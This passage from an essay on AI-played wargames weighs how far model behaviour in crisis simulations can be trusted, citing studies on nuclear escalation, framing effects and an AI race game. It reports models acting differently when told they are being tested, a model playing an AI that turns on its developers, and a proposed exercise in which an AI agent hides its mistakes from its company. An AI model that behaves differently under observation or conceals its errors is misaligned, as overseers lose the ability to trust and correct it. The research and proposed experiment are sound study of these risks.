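The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia then judged whether the model had behaved plausibly. They recognised its use of ambiguous and deniable actions, but some thought it was too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons or acted out of anger. Wolfe attributes this partly to the model's instructions, which penalised escalation. The model also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas that Russia does not sell there.

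### Why plausible behaviour may be wrong

When experts call a move plausible, they mean it fits what they know about Russia. Russia might never make it, or might do something every expert would have rejected. In Green's experiments, game theorists forecast the outcomes of real conflicts hardly better than chance. They were not specialists in the parties involved, but their results are a reason to test expert judgement rather than rely on it.

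Adjusting the model until experts are satisfied could make this worse. Wolfe recommends adding features such as sensitivity to humiliation and a leader's appetite for risk, which might make the model's Russia more realistic. But if the experts are wrong about how Russia reacts to humiliation, the adjusted model will contain the same mistake, and they will find it more convincing.

Wolfe acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether the model's behaviour is accurate. Researchers could have a model play one side of a real negotiation before it takes place, then compare its decisions with those the real negotiators make. Past negotiations are less suitable because their outcomes may be in the model's training data.

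### How models distort a game

A model may behave differently when it is told it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 situations. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and one dropped from 26.8 to almost zero.

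The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. That factor was the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, and civilian casualties for 12 of them with it. The mention of human values may have worked as a hint about the right answer, so the experiment does not show that subtler signs of a test would affect the models as strongly.

Presenting a decision as a game can make models more willing to take part. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the decision was a move in a board game. A model that launches missiles in a game might therefore refuse to do so outside it, and a model that behaves well in a safety test might not behave well in use.

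Models can also repeat familiar stories about countries. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which uses models to simulate a dispute over Greenland, warns that they reproduce expectations from their training data rather than real political psychology. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues put different countries into otherwise identical crises. Seven of eight models chose nuclear threats or attacks most often when they were advising North Korea. That might be sensible advice for North Korea, or the models might be repeating its reputation.

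Payne's models had a story to follow too, because their briefing described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures. Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool. Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same briefings. The briefings therefore did not fully determine the models' behavior, though the models may still have been copying different parts of the Cold War literature.

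*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that what people write about AI can become self-fulfilling once models train on it. One of its test questions asks a model what it will do now that it has found a way to improve itself. If the argument is right, a model that plays an AI in a game and turns against its developers may be acting out a story it has read. Organisers still can't dismiss the behaviour, because the same story could influence the model in real use.

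The results may also not apply to the next model. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which two companies race to develop AI. In each round, a company chooses either safe development or faster, unsafe development, which increases the company's risk of losing everything if it wins. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, and the later GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time.

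Models from different companies also vary. In Drinkall's simulated conflicts (*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, 2025), Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per game, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Even one model can be inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts. A single game with a single model is therefore weak evidence about AI in general.

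### What people add

People are still the best players when a game simulates an institution run by people. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four crisis simulations that university students had played. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched about 17% to 33% of the time.

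The low agreement does not prove that the models were unrealistic. Another group of students might also have chosen differently, and each role seems to have had only one group. Researchers would need several human groups to know how much agreement to expect.

People also try a wider range of strategies than models do. Pham and colleagues compared the models with 340 people who had played the AI race in an earlier study, and sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. The human players produced all 11, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. GPT-5.4-nano chose the unsafe option almost as often as people did on average, but its games followed a different mix of patterns. An organiser who runs one model a hundred times may therefore see fewer kinds of failure than one who recruits a hundred people.

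Different instructions can make a model's play more varied. When Pham and colleagues told GPT-5-nano to be more or less willing to take risks, the share of unsafe choices it made while leading a larger race ranged from about 6% to 63%. But someone has to think of those instructions, while human players bring their own habits and experience.

Human players may also be better at anticipating other people. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several contests. The models produced reasonable plans, but people's plans won more because they were better suited to what opponents did. Later models may close this gap.

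Neither human players nor models are a reliable guide to how systems far beyond present models would behave. A facilitator can tell a person to assume an ability that no AI has yet, such as copying itself onto any computer, and ask what an AI with that ability would do next. A model can follow the same instruction, but its training may make it refuse or hold back. Engineers can then have a current model attempt the parts of the person's plan that are already feasible.

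A rehearsal needs human players because it is meant to prepare the people who would have to respond. When Snow Globe completes an AI incident exercise in under a minute, no one at the organisation has practised calling the regulator or deciding who can shut the system down. A model can still be a useful opponent. Some players in the Arctic game felt constant pressure because the model answered so quickly, and a person playing the AI would struggle to create the same pressure.

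### Running the same game both ways

To find out what people add when they play an AI system, researchers could run the same scenario with people and with models in the AI role. The scenario might involve an AI agent that manages a company's data centres and has begun to hide its mistakes. Twenty groups of people would play the managers, the safety team and the regulator. A person would play the agent in ten randomly chosen groups, and a language model would play it in the other ten.

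Whether a person or a model played the AI, the player would get the same briefing, goals and powers. All communication would be in writing, and the organisers would delay the model's replies so that their speed did not identify it as a model. The other players and the adjudicator would not know whether the AI player was a person or a model.

After each game, a reviewer who didn't know whether a human or a model had played would list the failures. The reviewer might note that the safety team could not withdraw the agent's access and that the agent obeyed whichever manager wrote last. Engineers would then check the company's real procedures for the first failure and test a real agent for the second. Without these checks, the researchers would learn which player's games led to the longer list, but not which list was more accurate.

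Suppose the human games reveal 30 failures and the model games 20, with ten on both lists. Together they have found 40. If the two methods found failures independently, and all failures were equally easy to find, the estimated total would be:

30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

About 20 failures would then remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Here the true total would probably be higher than the estimate, because obvious failures tend to appear on both lists and models have learned from human writing. Both factors increase the overlap between the lists, which lowers the estimate.

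Two sets of human games would also produce different lists, so the researchers should check whether the human and model lists differ more than lists from two halves of the human games do. They should use models from several companies, tell some of them that they are being tested, and repeat the model games when new versions come out. The recorded human games could be a fixed comparison for each new model.

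No one seems to have published an experiment comparing the failures that people and models discover when they play the AI. Lamparth, Solopova, Pham and their colleagues all compared people and models in the same games, but the players represented governments, companies and other organisations, not the AI. They also compared the players' choices, not the failures they discovered. The AI Futures Project's planned online game, which models could join, would be a convenient place to run the experiment. The organisers could assign the AI's role to a person in some sessions and a model in others.
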